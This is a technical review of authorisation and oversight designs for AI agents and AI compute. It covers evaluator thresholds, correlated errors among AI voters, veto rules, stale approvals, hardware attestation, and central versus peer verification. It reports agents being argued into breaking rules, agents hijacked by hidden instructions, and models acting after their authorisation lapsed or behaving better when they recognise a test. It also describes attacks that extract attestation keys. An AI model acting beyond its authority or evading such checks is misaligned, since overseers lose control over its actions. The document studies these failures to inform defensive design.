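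Uchibeke offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into breaking the rules. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts, because arguments that can persuade a model have no effect on a fixed rule. A policy that refused every request would do equally well on this test, so evaluating the restrictive policy also requires measuring how often it allows legitimate requests.

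A written policy also depends on the facts available to it. The hospital's policy might allow the agent to delete any table whose name starts with "old", including this one, which the billing system still reads.

### The same request through several evaluators

The hospital could instead ask several evaluators, each with its own signing key. The database would store their public keys and delete the table only if enough evaluators had signed that exact command. This is a verifier threshold, with the database as the enforcement point.

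He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, developed a more elaborate version called the Distributed Trust Framework. Its evaluators approve a "Justification Proof", which is a structured record rather than a mathematical proof. For the hospital's request, it might contain:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Delete the table "old appointments" |
| Context | Which programs read the table, and whether any incident is under way |
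| Policy | The rules for deletions, with their version number |
| Risk | High, because the deletion is hard to reverse |
| Limit | This deletion only, within five minutes, and only if nothing is reading the table |

The record leaves out the agent's own reasoning, so a persuasive explanation from the agent carries no weight.

He and Yu's prototype has seven evaluators of five kinds. Two check policy, two check what else depends on the resource, one assesses risk, one simulates the change, and one can refer the request to a human. Each approves, rejects or abstains, and signs its answer. A coordinator then applies these rules:

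- If an evaluator with a veto rejects the request, or if the number of rejections reaches a set limit, the coordinator refuses it.
- Otherwise, if there are enough approvals, the coordinator approves it.
- In all other cases, the coordinator escalates it, for example to a human.

A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three kinds. For protected resources, the dependency checkers and the human-referral evaluator can also veto a change.

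After an approval, a component called the broker creates a temporary credential that allows only the approved change. The broker checks again that nothing is using the table before the deletion goes ahead. The database in this version receives only the credential, not the evaluators' signatures, so a compromised broker could issue credentials without any approvals. He and Yu assume that the broker and the coordinator are secure. Their framework has several parties judge each request, but the broker alone issues permission.

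All seven evaluators also read the same record. If that record omits the billing system, all seven might approve the deletion. He and Yu acknowledge that evaluators with a shared data source or blind spot give less protection than the same number of independent evaluators would.

### What the framework's tests measured

The prototype has about 4,500 lines of code and runs on Amazon's cloud. He and Yu tested it in a simulated environment with 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe. Some lacked information about dependencies or used outdated information, while others targeted protected resources or would have exceeded an approval. The framework blocked or escalated all 2,400.

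A simpler system that only checked a written policy let through 336 requests it should have refused, which He and Yu attribute to outdated or missing information. But they also report that it refused none of the 300 requests that exceeded their approval. If the 336 include those 300, outdated or missing information explains only the other 36, and if they don't, the total should be 636.

Tests with parts of the framework removed are more informative. An evaluator gave malformed output in 200 cases, and 61 of these requests would have gone ahead with only one evaluator. All 300 attempts to exceed an approval would have succeeded without the temporary credentials.

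The average decision took 58 milliseconds, not counting any time a human might need. He and Yu report that the framework processed all 2,000 emergency requests, but give no false refusal rate for the 7,600 acceptable requests in the test. They present the results as evidence that the mechanism enforces its configured rules, not that those rules are right.

### A key server for one household or company

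Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, take a different approach, based on a key distribution centre. This is a server that gives two parties a shared secret key so that they can recognise each other. A household, company or hospital can run its own, without a cloud provider. The process has six steps:

1. The user asks the server to let an agent use a website, and states how far to trust the agent.
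2. The server creates a session key and gives the user its ID, which the user passes to the agent.
3. The agent asks the server for the key. The server checks that the agent belongs to the right group, and gives it the key only once.
4. The website shows the agent a nonce. The agent combines the nonce with the key to calculate a code.
5. The website gets the same key from the server, repeats the calculation and compares the codes.
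6. If they match, the website lets the agent see the data that the user has allowed.

A highly trusted agent must authenticate again after two hours, and a low-trust agent after five minutes. In the tests, the website sent a low-trust agent the user's email address but not the phone number. The server refused agents from the wrong group and agents that requested a key twice. Every check worked as intended, but Kim and Kim ran only five trials per condition and have not yet formally verified the design.

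They call the underlying toolkit "fully decentralized" because anyone can run a server. Within one organisation, however, the server is a central controller.

| | Uchibeke | He and Yu | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | One tool call | One change to one resource | Access to chosen data on a website |
| Who decides | One policy service | Several evaluators, through a coordinator | The user, through a local server |
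| Usual duration | One call | Five minutes for a destructive change | Five minutes to two hours |
| Tests | 4,437 decisions, with a bounty for attackers | 10,000 synthetic requests | Five trials per condition |

The key server suits routine access, where evaluating every action would be excessive. But a trusted agent taken over by hidden instructions could misuse any of its permissions until the session ended.

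*SAGA* (2025) mixes central and peer-to-peer control. Users register their agents in a central directory, but an agent that accepts contact from another agent issues the access token itself. Users can deactivate only their own agents.

### Why agents with the same model may repeat one error

Suppose the hospital replaces its evaluators with five AI agents and requires three approvals. If all five use the same model, they may all overlook the billing system for the same reason, and the three-of-five rule will add little protection.

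*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of N correlated votes is worth:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between votes, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones. The paper measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from one model. Five votes are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes at a correlation of 0.53, and to 1.02 at 0.97.

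Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. They estimated the correlation between the hidden tendencies behind the votes. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated votes by one model, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. The average correlation was still about 0.6 for openly available models from different families.

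Adding more agents can't remove a shared error. In Li and Hai's simplest model, the error rate of a majority vote approaches this limit as the group grows:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one agent, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, even an unlimited number of agents would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 10.4% for three independent agents of the same accuracy.

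A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The benefit of using models from different developers is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family on the correlation in bad cases. Using different methods is a safer way to get independent judgements. A program that lists the database's current connections could detect the billing system even if every language model missed it.

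### Why one failed condition should block an action

Some systems add up risk scores instead of counting votes. Each warning signal m has a weight w, and the action may go ahead if the total is below a limit, τ:

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ < τ

Suppose the hospital gives a missing backup a weight of 0.45, a table in use 0.30 and a request outside maintenance hours 0.25, with a limit of 0.6. If only the backup is missing, the total is 0.45, and the agent may delete the table. Meeting the other two conditions offsets the missing backup, even though neither helps restore the data.

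Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argued that mandatory conditions should act as vetoes. If one fails, or if nobody knows whether it holds, the action must not go ahead, however good the other scores are. The system can then retry, ask a human or stop.

Zabolotnii tested both rules on constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to change a file. The weights and limit were the same as in the hospital example and came from an AI vendor's documentation. Of 63 changes that the system should have blocked, the score let through 56 and the vetoes let through none. The vetoes also blocked 2 of 87 harmless changes.

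However, a score with a lower limit made the same decisions as the vetoes. Zabolotnii proved that, for yes-or-no signals, the two methods agree whenever the limit is no greater than the smallest weight. With the hospital's weights, any limit up to 0.25 would work, because a single warning would be enough to refuse the request. A score is dangerous only if its settings let good results compensate for a failed condition.

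Neither rule can act on a danger that no detector flags. A model from another vendor wrote 79 new harmful changes without access to the detectors, and the vetoes and the adjusted score let through the same 35. Some of these fell outside what the detectors were meant to catch, but 16 were clear failures.

### When a threshold is still reasonable

A threshold makes sense when several evaluators answer the same uncertain question and no single answer should be decisive. For example, three simulations might estimate whether the deletion would slow the database down, and the hospital could accept any result that two of them agree on, so that one faulty simulation would not block the work.

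A k-of-n threshold rule makes less sense when the evaluators answer different questions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes three authorities. One checks whether the agent has permission for this type of action, another checks whether the action follows its owner's rules, and the third checks what the action would change on the target system. A two-of-three rule could approve an action that failed one of these checks, so the design combines the judgements conservatively.

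The right k depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Li and Hai found that choosing k this way, instead of always using a majority, reduced the average loss by about 13%. Accounting for correlations between the models' judgements raised the reduction to almost 16%. They also warn that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it seems if those judgements are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

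The hospital could combine both methods by making a backup mandatory and using a two-of-three rule for the simulations. But every extra veto increases the risk of false refusal, and Zabolotnii notes that refusals in a hospital can cause harm by delaying care.

### Approvals that go stale

An approval that was right when the evaluators gave it can be wrong by the time the agent acts. Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security notices about three AI agent products in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. In 12 cases, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other 5, something changed after the approval. For example, one product ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it.

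Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposed a way to detect such changes. The system gives each version of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch. For the hospital's request, it would work like this:

1. The hospital sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do.
2. The system stores evidence and the conditions under which it applies. A test might have shown that staff can restore a deleted table, provided the backup server is running.
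3. A policy uses the evidence that currently applies to decide what the agent may do now, within the ceiling.
4. The agent gets approval for the deletion under epoch 41, and the request joins a queue.
5. The backup server fails. The test result is still genuine but no longer applies, so the agent loses permission to delete tables, and the epoch becomes 42.
6. When the request reaches the enforcement point, its epoch is out of date, and the enforcement point refuses it.

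The agent, its credentials and the written policy have all stayed the same, so a system that cancelled approvals only when one of these changed would have deleted the table.

An agent's epoch changes only when its authority changes. But one epoch covers everything the agent may do, so a new limit on deletions would also cancel its pending approvals for unrelated work.

The epoch could also change after the enforcement point compares the epochs but before it sends the command. A database can prevent this by checking the epoch and deleting the table in a single transaction, a group of steps that other changes can't interrupt. This is harder with an outside service, such as a bank, that doesn't track epochs.

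### Tests and limits of continuous authorisation

Shajari tested a prototype with an AI trading agent and a simulated broker:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tried an action or a type of asset outside its permission | The system refused before the request reached the broker |
| A different model replaced the one the owner had tested | The agent's authority shrank |
| The market entered untested conditions and then recovered | The limit per order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped, until conditions recovered |
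| Two policies used the same evidence | One allowed orders up to $1,000 without live trading, and the other up to $5,000 with it |
| Someone changed the dashboard's colour theme | The epoch and existing approvals stayed valid |
| The agent used an approval from an earlier epoch | The system refused, and the broker received nothing |

These tests cover one field and a broker that the prototype controlled. In the last test, the old approval went straight to the enforcement point rather than waiting in a queue, and no outside service was involved. Shajari wrote the framework and the tests, has applied for patents on related work, and has not compared the system with other forms of continuous authorisation.

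The tests also supplied each change directly, so they don't show whether the system would detect one by itself. If nobody reports that the backup server has failed, the epoch stays at 41. Someone must also have recorded that the restore test depends on that server. Shajari lists other open problems. An attacker could send false reports of trouble to cancel an agent's approvals, and an agent that recognises a test might behave better during the test than in real work.

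The hospital can't rely on the agent to notice a change. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. The models had instructions to act only while both still held. Without a notice, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authorisation in 25 of 36 cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, these numbers fell to 1 and 0, but two smaller models still completed the task without authorisation in 10 and 15 cases.

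Services that checked the approval at the moment of the change refused every unauthorised change. Santos-Grueiro suggests that, if the approval service and the database are separate, the approval service issue a single-use, short-lived permit for one exact change. If the hospital withdraws its approval after the service issues the permit, the agent can still delete the table until the permit expires.

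## How do the two architectures compare on trust, failure and attack?

An authorisation system has to allow for several kinds of failure, including a permit that outlasts the approval behind it. Two versions of the twelve-component server show how central and peer verification handle these failures differently. Both versions are hypothetical, although the central one resembles NVIDIA's commercial check.

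In the central version, a controller in the owner's office checks every component once an hour and signs an approval for each one that passes. In the peer version, each component checks the other eleven once an hour and needs signed approvals from seven of them. An attacker therefore needs seven dishonest peers to get a bad component accepted, and five to block a good one.

The other rules are the same in both versions. An approval lasts four hours. Components exchange data only with others that have a valid approval, and the server runs as long as all four switches and at least six accelerators have one.

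### Altered firmware on one component

Suppose an attacker alters the firmware on accelerator 5 but can't reach the key that signs its evidence. In both versions, the altered chip stays approved until the next check, which may be almost an hour away. That check detects the change because the measurement no longer matches the reference value. Accelerator 5 then loses its approval, and the job can continue on the other seven accelerators, whereas an altered switch would stop the whole server.

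In the peer version, accelerator 5 is also a verifier, so it can accuse healthy peers or vouch for bad ones, but its single vote isn't enough to succeed at either. To recover, the owner restores the firmware, replaces the session keys that accelerator 5 shared, and returns to data saved before its last good check. In the peer version, the other components should also discard any verdicts it has signed since that check.

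### A compromised or missing verifier

An attacker who takes over the controller can approve the altered accelerator. The other eleven components will accept it, because they check only the controller's signature. The attacker can also stop the server by refusing every component. If the controller manages 1,000 such servers, the attacker can approve or refuse any of their 12,000 components.

To recover, the owner has to install a new controller key in every component, cancel the old approvals and check everything again. If the controller kept only its verdicts, it may be hard to tell which past approvals were false. The owner can prepare by having the controller copy the chips' signed evidence to storage that the controller can't alter. A second verifier can appraise that evidence later and treat any approval without evidence as suspect.

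An attacker who takes over one peer verifier gains one vote in eleven, which is too few to get an unauthorised component approved or to block an authorised one. The owner can remove that verifier and keep the system running, unless the verifier is a switch.

An outage has similar effects. If the controller crashes, nothing can renew approvals, and the server stops within four hours. If one accelerator crashes in the peer version, each of the others can still get up to ten approvals and needs only seven.

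### A leaked attestation key

Suppose an attacker extracts the secret key that signs accelerator 5's evidence. The attacker can then run any firmware and sign a report that shows the approved version. The controller accepts the report, and so do all eleven peers, because they all follow the same certificate chain to the same manufacturer. Eleven approvals therefore give no more assurance than one, and raising the threshold doesn't help, because the fault is in the evidence and not in the verifiers.

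*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected virtual machines, explains that a verifier has to trust AMD to have built no backdoors into the chip, kept its root keys secure, written security firmware without exploitable flaws, and distributed authentic certificates. A controller and a group of peers would depend equally on AMD for all of this.

TEE.fail, one of the physical attacks that Sakurai describes, extracts secrets from both Intel and AMD server processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000, and the secrets included attestation keys, some from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The researchers behind the attack also showed that an attacker could use stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protection.

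Intel acknowledges that physical attacks of this kind can reach attestation keys, but considers them outside the scope of its memory encryption. It maintains this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), although the attack extends earlier work to three newer generations of server processor. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root attestation secret from one older generation of AMD server processors.

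The danger from physical attacks depends on who has the machine. A thief can work on a stolen server undisturbed, whereas a hospital that rents a server has to trust the cloud company's staff and buildings. The AMD primer notes that the company hosting the hardware usually also runs the software that manages the virtual machines. Under the security model, customers don't have to trust the company to run that software honestly, but they do have to trust it to protect the hardware.

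Attestation alone can't show whether this trust is justified. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), an attestation report contains no evidence that the machine is somewhere safe from physical attack. The paper proposes tying the machine to the cloud provider's site by matching each report with a statement from a security chip that the provider has endorsed.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party host the auditing machine, so that nobody with a reason to cheat can touch it. This is easier with a central controller, because the owner can put one verifier in a guarded building. Peer verifiers are part of the server, so they are in the hands of whoever has it.

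A leaked key does more damage if devices share it. Devices in SIMPLE+ share secret keys, as they do in PADS, and Ahmadi and colleagues point out that an attacker who captures one device can impersonate the whole group. In another protocol, SANA, each device has its own signing key, which limits the damage to the captured device.

Some of the protocols they reviewed detect capture by assuming that a physical attack takes a device offline for some minimum time, and treating any device that stays silent for longer as compromised. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar safeguard for AI accelerators, which would frequently send an "all OK" signal so that someone could investigate any that stopped. These checks can't catch an attacker who extracts the key before the device joins the group. Unless the owner fixes the list of members in advance, an attacker could buy seven genuine chips, extract their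 keys and enrol them as seven voters.

Once the owner learns of the leak, every verifier must stop accepting the key. Sakurai warns that a manufacturer may take time to revoke a certificate, because someone must first report the problem to it. An organisation that issues its own certificates for its machines can revoke one sooner. In Sakurai's tests, checking a list of revoked certificates added less than a millisecond. After revocation, the owner has to replace the chip or securely give it a new key.

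### A split network

If a fault cuts the link between the server and the owner's office, nobody is deceived, but the controller can't renew approvals, so the central version stops within four hours. The peer version keeps running because its components can still reach one another.

If a split inside the server separates accelerators 7 and 8 from the other ten components, the peer-to-peer version continues with six accelerators. Each of the ten components can still reach nine peers and renew its approval, while accelerators 7 and 8 can reach only each other and lose theirs. The two sides can't both keep running, because each component needs approval from seven peers. Two groups of eight would take sixteen components, and the server has twelve. In the central version, the result depends on which side can reach the controller. If only accelerators 7 and 8 can reach it, the whole server stops.

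When the network recovers, the components should exchange any revocation notices they missed before they exchange data.

### A revoked permission

The owner may withdraw permission from a component that has nothing wrong with it, such as accelerator 5 when it is about to be sold. Its evidence will still pass every check. In the central version, the owner changes one entry in the controller's list. The controller then stops renewing the approval and sends the other components a message to stop exchanging data with accelerator 5. If an attacker blocks that message, the approval still expires within four hours.

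In the peer version, the owner sends every component a signed notice. Accelerator 5 can renew its approval as long as seven peers haven't received the notice, so the notice has to reach at least five peers to stop this. If each component that has the notice passes it to one new component per round, eight will have it after three rounds and 10,000 after 14. But if an attacker cuts the server off from the owner before the notice arrives, the peers can keep renewing one another's approvals indefinitely.

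The owner can prevent this by having the peers refuse all renewals unless they have a recent, signed revocation list. The server would then stop soon after losing its outside link, as in the central version, because a system that must respond to the owner's latest decision can't run indefinitely without hearing from the owner.

Policy changes are also harder to coordinate between peers. Suppose the owner is updating the accelerators' firmware from version 1 to version 2, and six of the twelve components have received a policy that accepts only version 2, while the other six still accept only version 1. An accelerator needs approval from seven peers, but at most six accept its version, so every accelerator will fail its next check whichever version it runs. To avoid this, the policy has to accept both versions until the update has reached every component, which gives attackers more time to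 exploit flaws in version 1. A controller can change the policy in one step, although it also has to accept both versions for a while if the accelerators update at different times.

### A healthy component that fails

Suppose the owner has updated the firmware on accelerator 5, but a verifier still has the old reference value and wrongly rejects the accelerator. In the central version, accelerator 5 stops. If all eight accelerators have the new firmware, the whole server stops, but the owner only has to correct one file. In the peer version, accelerator 5 keeps running if only one verifier is outdated. If five are outdated, it stops, and the owner has to find and correct all five.

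The cause of a rejection is usually easier to find with a controller, because one record shows which part of the check failed. In the peer version, the owner has to collect eleven records, but the number of rejections may help locate the fault. One rejection suggests a fault in the verifier that issued it, while eleven suggest a fault in accelerator 5 or its connection.

Many peer protocols don't guarantee that an "unhealthy" result is correct. In Ahmadi and colleagues' classification, 16 of the 40 protocols are designed to make only their "healthy" results reliable. One protocol, CoRA, first produces a single result for the whole group and looks for the faulty device only if that result is bad.

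| Event | Central version | Peer version | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator 5 has altered firmware | The next check deceives nobody, and accelerator 5 stops | Same | Restore the firmware and replace shared session keys |
| An attacker controls a verifier | Every component may be deceived, and the attacker chooses what stops | One vote deceives nobody and stops nothing | Central: replace the controller's key and recheck everything. Peer: remove one verifier |
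| Accelerator 5's attestation key leaks | The controller is deceived, and nothing stops | All the peers are deceived, and nothing stops | Revoke the key, then replace the chip or its key |
| The network splits | Nobody is deceived. Components that can't reach the controller stop within four hours | Nobody is deceived. Components that can't reach seven peers stop within four hours | Reconnect, and exchange revocation notices before data |
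| The owner revokes accelerator 5's permission | Nobody is deceived. Accelerator 5 stops at once, or within four hours if the message is blocked | Peers without the notice are deceived. Accelerator 5 may continue until the notice reaches five of them | Resend blocked notices. To undo a mistaken revocation, correct one list or all the peers' lists |
| Healthy accelerator 5 fails its check | The controller is deceived, and accelerator 5 stops | Outdated peers are deceived. Accelerator 5 stops if at least five reject it | Central: correct one policy. Peer: correct each outdated copy |

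### What an attacker has to reach

The controller is a single valuable target, but the owner can concentrate defences on it. The controller can be a small program on a guarded machine with few administrators, and outside experts can audit it. Peer verification puts checking software, reference values and a list of members on all twelve components, which mainly do other work.

Peer-to-peer verification also gives a hostile component more ways to attack. In the central version, accelerator 5 sends its evidence only to the controller. In the peer version, eleven other components read that evidence, and a flaw in the software they use to read it could let accelerator 5 take them over during the check. An attacker who needs seven votes might get all of them this way.

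| What the attacker reaches | Result in the central version | Result in the peer version |
|---|---|---|
| One component's attestation key | False evidence about that component | The same, plus one vote |
| One verifier | Control of every approval | One vote |
| Updates to the checking software | Control of every approval | Control of every approval, if all peers use the same software |
| The manufacturer's root key | False evidence about any of its chips | The same |

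The number of votes matters only in the first two rows, because in the last two the attacker bypasses the vote through something all the verifiers share.

Peer verification also needs more messages. One round of central checks takes 36 messages (twelve nonces, twelve sets of evidence and twelve decisions). In the peer version, each component sends a nonce, its evidence and its verdicts to eleven others, which takes 3 × 12 × 11 = 396 messages. That is a trivial load for one server, but the number of messages, like the number of checks, grows roughly with the square of the number of components. If each component combines the nonces it receives, it can sign its evidence once for all its peers instead of once for each.

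### Cheating or malfunction

A failed check is much harder to interpret when someone has a motive to cheat. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers two rival states that have agreed to limit their use of AI. If a hash doesn't match, the cause could be a hidden violation, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the checking software, and the mismatch looks the same in each case.

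Accidental failures can outnumber violations. For example, a verifier might check ten million workloads, one of which breaks the rules. If one compliant workload in a million fails the check by accident, there will be about ten accidental failures and at most one caused by a violation.

If the verifier excuses failures as malfunctions, a cheater can hide among them, but if it treats every failure as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya therefore proposes testing the system in advance to learn which accidents are typical. The two sides would also agree on a procedure in which the accused side discloses more and more information until investigators can determine whether the cause was error or malice. The details of that procedure have yet to be settled.

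### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

Rival states might also refuse to trust each other's chips, or a chip from any common supplier. Cankaya's design avoids the need for one:

1. Devices on the network cables of the AI servers hash the data that passes through. Only the hashes go to the verifying state.
2. The state that owns the servers keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it.
3. The verifying state later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the data behind them.
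4. This data goes to an isolated environment inside the owner's facility, which contains at least two computers. Each state trusts one of them.
5. Both computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the AI computation and look for violations.
6. They compare their conclusions, and a result leaves the environment only if they agree.

This is a two-of-two verifier threshold, so either state can block a result but neither can forge one alone. Blocking a result creates a disagreement, which triggers an investigation. If the owner can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but the repeated computation gives a different output, the cause might be a false claim or a technical fault, so this also leads to an investigation.

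The owner also needs protection, because the verifying state's equipment handles the owner's secrets. Optical splitters give both states identical copies of everything that leaves this equipment, and the owner recalculates the hashes to check that they contain no other information. A simple splitter consists of fused glass fibres without any digital logic, so both states can inspect it. The verifying state's computer could still leak one bit of information through whether it deliberately disagrees. Cankaya suggests agreeing on a maximum number of such faults.

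Random sampling works because a state that wants to cheat secretly must avoid being caught even once. If the verifying state checks 1% of workloads, a cheater who runs 500 forbidden ones has less than a 1% chance that none is checked.

The design relies on physical security rather than attestation keys, so leaked keys alone wouldn't defeat it. This security includes guards, sensors and inspections to make sure nobody bypasses the devices on the cables. The design can't check a data centre that the verifying state doesn't know about.

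Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count the search for hidden data centres as part of verification. They propose six largely independent layers: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A whistleblower's report doesn't depend on a chip maker's root key, so these layers could provide the independence that eleven peers that share a root key lack. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but it's unclear how well they would work.

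### Many small circuits or one enclosed processor

The choice between central and distributed control also comes up inside a single chip. Ansari compares Petrie's embedded off-switch, which has thousands of security blocks, with flexHEG, which has one guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure.

The blocks provide redundancy, but they are spread across the chip with no protective boundary around them. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers added defences against physical attacks. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that such defences use considerable space and power.

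A guarantee processor is easier to protect because designers can concentrate on one enclosure. But it's a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the accelerator by handling all the data going in and out.

A cheaper option is to adapt the performance counters that chips such as the H100 already have. Ansari considers this the weakest of the three against a determined attacker, because the counters were built for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements.

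The best choice depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid costs to look mostly for software flaws. Well-funded groups could also physically attack selected chips. A state could take individual chips apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, so the more serious threat is a backdoor added during design or manufacture that could defeat the blocks or the guarantee processor. Ansari concludes that chips needn't be tamper-proof, as long as tampering costs most attackers more than compliance and leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

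Each guarantee processor is a central controller for its own accelerator, but the example server would have eight, which could check one another as peers. An attacker who broke into one enclosure would control one accelerator and learn the session keys it shared, but the other seven enclosures would remain intact. Petrie and Aarne also consider enclosing several accelerators together, which would probably be quicker to design, but a single break-in would give access to all of them.

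The decision inside an enclosure can be divided too. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same checks on several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and comparing the results. They warn that this may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip. The risk is greatest if all the processors must agree. With three processors and a majority vote, the other two could overrule the compromised one.

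### Combining central and peer control

The simplest hybrid replaces the single controller with several. A controller that is out of service 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. With three such controllers and a two-of-three rule, approvals would be unavailable for about 2.6 hours a year, as long as the outages are independent. An attacker would also have to take over two controllers to approve a bad component. Checking the server would take 108 messages per round, compared with 396 in the peer version. The controllers should run different software in different places, and each should receive the evidence directly. Even then, they would all accept a forged report signed with a leaked key.

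Another approach keeps the policy central but moves the checks closer to the components. With 1,000 servers, a central controller could check one local verifier in each server, which would check that server's twelve components. Ahmadi and colleagues found several protocols with a similar structure. FeSA trusts its local verifiers, SHeLA checks them periodically, and ESDRA uses reputation scores to decide when to check them. If an attacker takes over one local verifier, the damage is limited to that server's twelve components and lasts until the controller notices.

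Hybrids can also divide trust differently. Sakurai describes a scheme in which a central server checks each machine and gives it an identity that other verifiers accept without repeating the check. In Sakurai's own design, the organisation only certifies which machines it manages, and each verifier checks the hardware evidence itself. A dishonest organisation could then lie about where a machine is, but not about what it's running, unless it could also forge the evidence. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead divides the decision about location among its members, who vote on which machines to add to a shared register, but verifiers still have to fetch the register from a central database.

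Any of these designs can use short-lived approvals, which a central authority issues and each component enforces locally. The server can then keep running through a brief outage of the authority. If an approval lasts for time L and components renew it at intervals of R, the server can survive an outage of at least L − R. A revoked component that misses the notice can keep running for at most L after it is revoked.

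| Approval lasts | Renewed every | Shortest outage that could stop the server | Longest a revoked component can run | Renewals per component per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 1,440 |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4 hours | 24 |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 23 hours | 1 day | 24 |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days | 1 |

Frequent renewal lets the server survive an outage that lasts for most of an approval's lifetime. Surviving a longer outage requires longer-lasting approvals, which also let a revoked component run for longer.

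Expiry can slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. Ansari describes a licensing proposal in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. This could leave enough capacity for an engineer to diagnose a fault, but a chip that handles secret data would still need to erase its keys.

Expiry times also require a clock that the component's owner can't change. Otherwise, a thief could keep an old approval valid by setting the clock back. Petrie and Aarne therefore include a reliable clock among the requirements for a guarantee processor.
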